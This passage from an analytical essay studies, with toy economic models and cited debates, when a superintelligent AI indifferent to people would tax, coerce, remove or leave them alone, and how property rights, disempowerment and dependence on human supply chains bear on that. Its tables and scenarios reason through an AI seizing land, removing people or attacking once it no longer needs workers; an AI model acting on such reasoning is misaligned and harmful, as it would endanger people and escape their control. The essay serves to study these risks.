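The computing power needed to replace someone also matters, and the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling fast. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page puts the fall at about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. If an AI could do a job for $100,000 a year now, two more years at that rate would bring the cost below $600. Epoch AI measured this trend on tests of math, science and games, so it is a poor guide to manual jobs. For desk work, the trend suggests that a wage tied to the cost of replacement could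 drop quickly.

Other economists argue that computing power will stay limited. An article from Econlib gives the example of a radiologist who keeps the tasks that need context and judgment, because the computing power those tasks would take could instead diagnose thousands of scans. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of leading AI models at once. A copy running nonstop would work about as many hours a week as four people, so together the copies would work the hours of about 140 to 720 million full-time workers, compared with more than 3.5 billion workers in the world. But Epoch AI also estimated that the chips could run billions of copies of smaller, more efficient models, so the limit mainly protects people whose work needs the leading models.

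Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *AGI will not make labor worthless* that people differ enough from AIs to specialize and trade with them, which horses could not do with engines. One reply is that the land and energy that keep a person alive could support more AI labor instead. The economist Noah Smith, who stresses the limits on computing power, concedes a version of this. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes him as saying that AI owners could bid up the price of energy until people cannot afford food. He expects governments to prevent this, so the argument depends on politics rather than comparative advantage.

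People may also prefer to buy some services from other people, such as care or live performance. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, suggests that services in this "relational sector" may stay scarce. The sector could support many jobs as long as the customers have money. But an AI that cares nothing for people has no reason to prefer a human nurse or singer. The customers would have to be people with income from property or the state, so the sector would spread income among people without bringing in any from the AI.

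Rising wages in the next few years would not show that people will be safe from such an AI. In a talk titled *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek expects automation to raise wages until it passes some threshold, and then to make them collapse. Wages rise before the threshold because people do the tasks that machines cannot, and more machines make those tasks more valuable.

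### When patience stops protecting people

Low wages would not by themselves make an AI take people's property. Thompson's monopolist ASI taxes people instead of seizing everything if it is patient enough:

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

In the earlier example, the yearly tax *T* was 20, while seizing everything brought in *S* = 100 at once and *s* = 5 a year afterward. An ASI with a discount factor above 0.84 therefore preferred the tax.

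Thompson assumes that *T* is always larger than *s*. Suppose instead that machines work the seized land without people and produce 25 a year. The condition becomes 75*δ* ≥ 80, which no discount factor below 1 can satisfy. If the ASI seizes the land, it gets more in the first year and in every later year.

| Discount factor | Value of taxing every year | Value of seizing, if *s* is 25 | Gain from seizing |
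|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 200 | 325 | 125 |
| 0.99 | 2,000 | 2,575 | 575 |
| 0.999 | 20,000 | 25,075 | 5,075 |

Suppose that removing people also has a one-time cost of 500, perhaps because they resist. Patience then makes seizure more attractive. An ASI that cares mostly about the near future won't pay 500 to gain 5 a year, but a patient one, with a discount factor above about 0.988, will. Thompson warned that designing AIs to care only about the near future could backfire, but in this example such an AI would leave people alone.

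A Highland landlord made nearly the same comparison when sheep farmers offered more than his tenants' rent and labor were worth to him. Thompson's conclusion that a patient ASI would tax people is sound for an ASI that cannot replace them, but it is hard to say how long an ASI would be unable to do so.

### Hiring, coercing, removing or leaving people alone

We can redo the yearly calculation from the historical cases with values that might fit an AI. Suppose a person's work is worth 8 a year to the AI, because a machine could do the same work for that much, but only 7 under coercion. The person needs 10 a year to live, and cheap monitoring has cut the enforcement cost to 1. The AI would lose 2 a year by hiring someone who has to live on the wage, and 4 a year by coercing that person.

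The AI therefore has no motive to enslave people and, since it has no use for their work, loses nothing by letting them die. It will either remove them or leave them alone, and leaving them alone makes it no better or worse off. Its choice depends on *R*, the yearly value of the land and other resources they use, and *k*, the yearly cost of removing them.

| Situation | *R* | *k* | Gain from removing, *R* − *k* | Best choice for the AI |
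|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources plentiful, people hard to remove | 2 | 6 | −4 | Leave them alone |
| Resources plentiful, people easy to remove | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Remove them |
| Resources scarce, people hard to remove | 15 | 20 | −5 | Leave them alone |
| Resources scarce, people easy to remove | 15 | 0.5 | 14.5 | Remove them |

The second row matters most for the debate because it shows that plentiful resources don't protect people who are easy to remove. The AI gains little by taking the resources these people use, but it gives up even less to do so.

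Owning property could help people, because someone who already has enough to live on might work for 3 a year, and hiring that person would earn the AI 5. The AI would then remove people only if *R* − *k* were more than 5, so people in the second row would be safe, but people in the fourth still would not. This assumes that the AI has not taken their property.

### How much the AI would gain by taking everything

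Yudkowsky argues that abundant resources elsewhere in the solar system would not give a superintelligence a reason to give up Earth's. He is responding to optimists, who sometimes argue that it would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with collectors to capture its light. Leaving a gap so that sunlight still reached Earth would mean giving up about 0.000000045 percent of that light. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who could use it.

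The comparison holds for an ASI that cares nothing for people, and Yudkowsky claims no more than that. But sparing the sunlight would take so little from an ASI that one with even a slight concern for people, or a slight need for them, might do it. By the rule in Mohseni's model, an AI would give up the sunlight if losing human support would lower its productivity by more than about one part in two billion. It would only have to keep the people whose support it needed, though, so an ASI that needed a thousand technicians could house them somewhere and take the rest of the planet.

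Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that at least one ASI wants as much energy as it can get. He thinks this is likely because companies train AIs to be persistent on hard problems, and a company that built an unambitious ASI would then build another. If every ASI wanted only a few power stations, *R* would be close to zero. An ambitious ASI, however, would at first be able to reach Earth's mines, power plants and farmland but not the rest of the solar system, so people's resources would be worth most to it then.

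Thompson considers a self-sufficient ASI that doesn't want anything people own. It would have little reason to steal, but its activities might still harm people, for example through pollution. He suggests people could pay it to stop. If the pollution costs people 100 and stopping it would cost the ASI 30, any payment between 30 and 100 leaves both better off. Thompson adds that the greater the harm, the more reason people have to find a way to pay.

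People might have little to offer an ASI in exchange for their safety. They could bargain only with something it wanted, and it would then have a reason to take that thing instead. Enslaved field hands likewise had too little to offer for their freedom. A bargain could work if people had something the ASI could not seize, such as knowledge it lacked or a credible promise not to obstruct it. If the ASI were much stronger than people, they would probably have few such things.

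### What it would cost to remove people

An AI would lose a lot by trying to remove people who could fight back, switch off power stations or destroy the equipment it wants. It would lose less as it took over those systems. The AI would also have more reason to remove people if they were dangerous. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could compete with the first. An AI worried about this would gain by disabling people even if their land were worthless to it. It might only need to take away their computer factories, which would harm people less than extinction.

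An AI might also displace people without force. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, describes how AIs could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials in ordinary markets. People might stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, or they might struggle to afford necessities, which it calls absolute disempowerment.

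Suppose people own 90 percent of all wealth and AIs own 10 percent. After spending, people's wealth grows by 5 percent a year and the AIs' by 10 percent. After a century, people are about 130 times richer but own only 8 percent of the total. If the price of land has risen in line with total wealth, by a factor of about 1,500, people who sold their land at the start and invested the money can buy back less than a tenth of it. People who kept their land still own it and can let it for a very high rent.

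### Who would enforce people's property rights

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that people need not be poor when wages are low, because they can live on investments, rents and government payments. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. But the economics supports part of it. In the earlier table, when labor and capital both grew tenfold, wages fell by a fifth while rents rose almost eightfold. Someone who had received 9 from wages and 1 from rent would see their total income rise from 10 to about 15, while someone who had received all 10 from wages would drop to about 8.

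They compare this to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens receive generous pensions. If automation raised American GDP tenfold and taxes rose with it, they calculate, the government could pay everyone over 18 more than $150,000 a year. They acknowledge that people who own almost nothing could be in danger, but think the risk is small in rich democracies because welfare spending has grown with income for a century.

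Qatar shows that a small group can live well on other people's labor when it controls the police and the borders. The migrants cannot vote the citizens' benefits away or take their land. If the workers were superintelligent AIs, they would be stronger than the people living on their output. Barnett also compares people after AGI to today's retirees, who live on property and pensions even though everyone else could easily overpower them. But retirees vote, they have children and former colleagues among the people who enforce the law, and most workers expect to be old one day.

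AIs might uphold people's property rights out of self-interest. *The case for AI property rights*, an essay by the blogger Guive, argues that expropriation is unattractive even when it is easy, because it makes other owners fear they will be next. If AIs own property under the same laws as people, they have a reason to preserve those laws.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say nobody considers a farmer a thief for taking his hens' eggs, and AIs could likewise respect one another's property without respecting ours, especially if they could inspect each other's code to check who was trustworthy. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the important decisions. They predict that the human residents would soon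 hold the real power regardless of the laws.

History supports both arguments to some extent. British settlers had courts that protected one another's land, and they still trusted their own titles while taking land from native people. But when Parliament abolished slavery, it compensated the slaveholders, whose property the law protected, and gave the enslaved nothing. Guive's argument therefore works only if AIs have some reason to include people among those whose property is protected. Shared companies and contracts could provide one at first, because a rule that took property from human owners might also ruin AIs that had lent them money. As AIs came to own nearly everything, few of them would lose much from such a rule.

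*Superintelligence and Law*, from the Institute for Law & AI, raises the possibility that AIs will write, interpret and administer law as well as obey it. If so, people could lose control of what "shared law" protects, even if the law itself survives. The paper notes that law made by AIs would challenge legal theories that base the law's legitimacy on its human origins.

Kulveit and his co-authors think people could lose this protection even if no AI tried to rob them. Governments need people as taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need them as workers and customers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and workers receive about 60 percent of GDP as pay. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The writers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a similar problem the "intelligence curse", after the resource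 curse, in which governments with oil income neglect their people because they don't depend on the people's work.

The resource curse isn't inevitable. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still spends the income on its citizens. This gives some support to Barnett's view that rich democracies will share the proceeds of automation. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians to staff its ministries, courts and army, so we can't infer from its success how a state would behave if it didn't need people at all.

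### How far AI still depends on people

As of October 2026, AI depends on human work at nearly every physical stage. People mine the metals, run the chip factories, build the power stations and install the servers. Robots do part of this work, but no company has shown that it can build and maintain the whole supply chain without people. The supply of chips is also fragile. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, in a model that includes a disruption of supplies from Taiwan. An AI that turned against people today would face a much larger shock, because it would lose the workers in every country's factories at once.

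As long as it needs some human work, even a selfish AI would have reason to avoid a war or an epidemic that stopped chip production. It would also have reason to keep engineers, electricians and their suppliers at work, by pay or by force. It would have less reason to protect the many people whose work it did not need. And it would gain from building robots that could replace the workers it still needed.

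In Salib and Goldstein's model, where an attack yields 5,000 once and trade yields 3 a round, cooperation can break down if both sides foresee when the AI will stop needing people. Suppose a round is a day, the AI will need people for ten more years, and neither side discounts the future. Trade is worth more than attack for about the first five and a half years, after which too few rounds remain for trade to match it. If people expect an attack then, they gain by striking a little earlier, and the AI gains by striking before that. This reasoning can repeat until both sides have reason to attack now, which returns them to the prisoner's dilemma that Salib and Goldstein want legal rights for AIs to solve. The effect is weaker if nobody knows when the AI will stop needing people, as is the case today.

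People could demand guarantees for their land and savings during the years when an AI still needed human workers. Like the Russian serfs, they would then have to hold a stronger party to its promise. Once the AI no longer needed human workers, it could break that promise unless people still controlled something it could not quickly replace, such as its power supply.
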